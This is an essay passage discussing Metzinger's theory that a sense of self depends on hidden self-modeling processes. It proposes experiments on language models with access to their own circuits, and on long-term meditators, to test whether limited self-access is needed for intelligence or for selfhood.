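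Metzinger could accept this for most purposes. By "hidden" he means unavailable to attention, and he says explicitly that a system can still have theoretical knowledge of itself. Neuroscientists who believe his theory still feel like someone, and a robot that read about its self-model in a log might too. His theory implies that if the robot could attend directly to the stages that build the model, the model would seem less like a self while it did so, and perhaps like one again when it stopped. He says some human emotions switch back and forth in this way. So even on his view, a self may require only that a system usually doesn't attend to these stages, not that it is unable to.

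### What would decide between the views

An experiment could in principle settle whether intelligence requires limited self-access. Researchers could train two copies of a language model and give one continuous access to accurate descriptions of its own features and circuits, with enough extra computing power to use them. If that copy learned to report how it adds and still added as well as the other, addition would not require the model's workings to be hidden from it. If it got worse at many tasks however much computing power it had, and descriptions of some other network did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that self-access itself does harm. Researchers can't run this experiment for most tasks yet because they don't have accurate descriptions.

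The sense of self is harder to test, because a language model has read countless human accounts of having one and can produce another whether or not it has access to its own processing. A fair test would need systems that had never encountered such accounts. Some would be able to attend to how their self-models are constructed, and others would not. If only the second kind came to describe themselves as a single subject behind their thoughts, that would support Metzinger's prediction. If both kinds did, that would count against it, though he could reply that describing a self is not the same as experiencing one. Long-term meditators offer another test, because some report that the sense of self fades when they observe closely how it arises. If researchers could confirm that these meditators gain access to earlier stages of processing, and that they reason as well as ever while the sense of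 self is absent, then hiding those stages might be necessary for a sense of self but not for intelligence.
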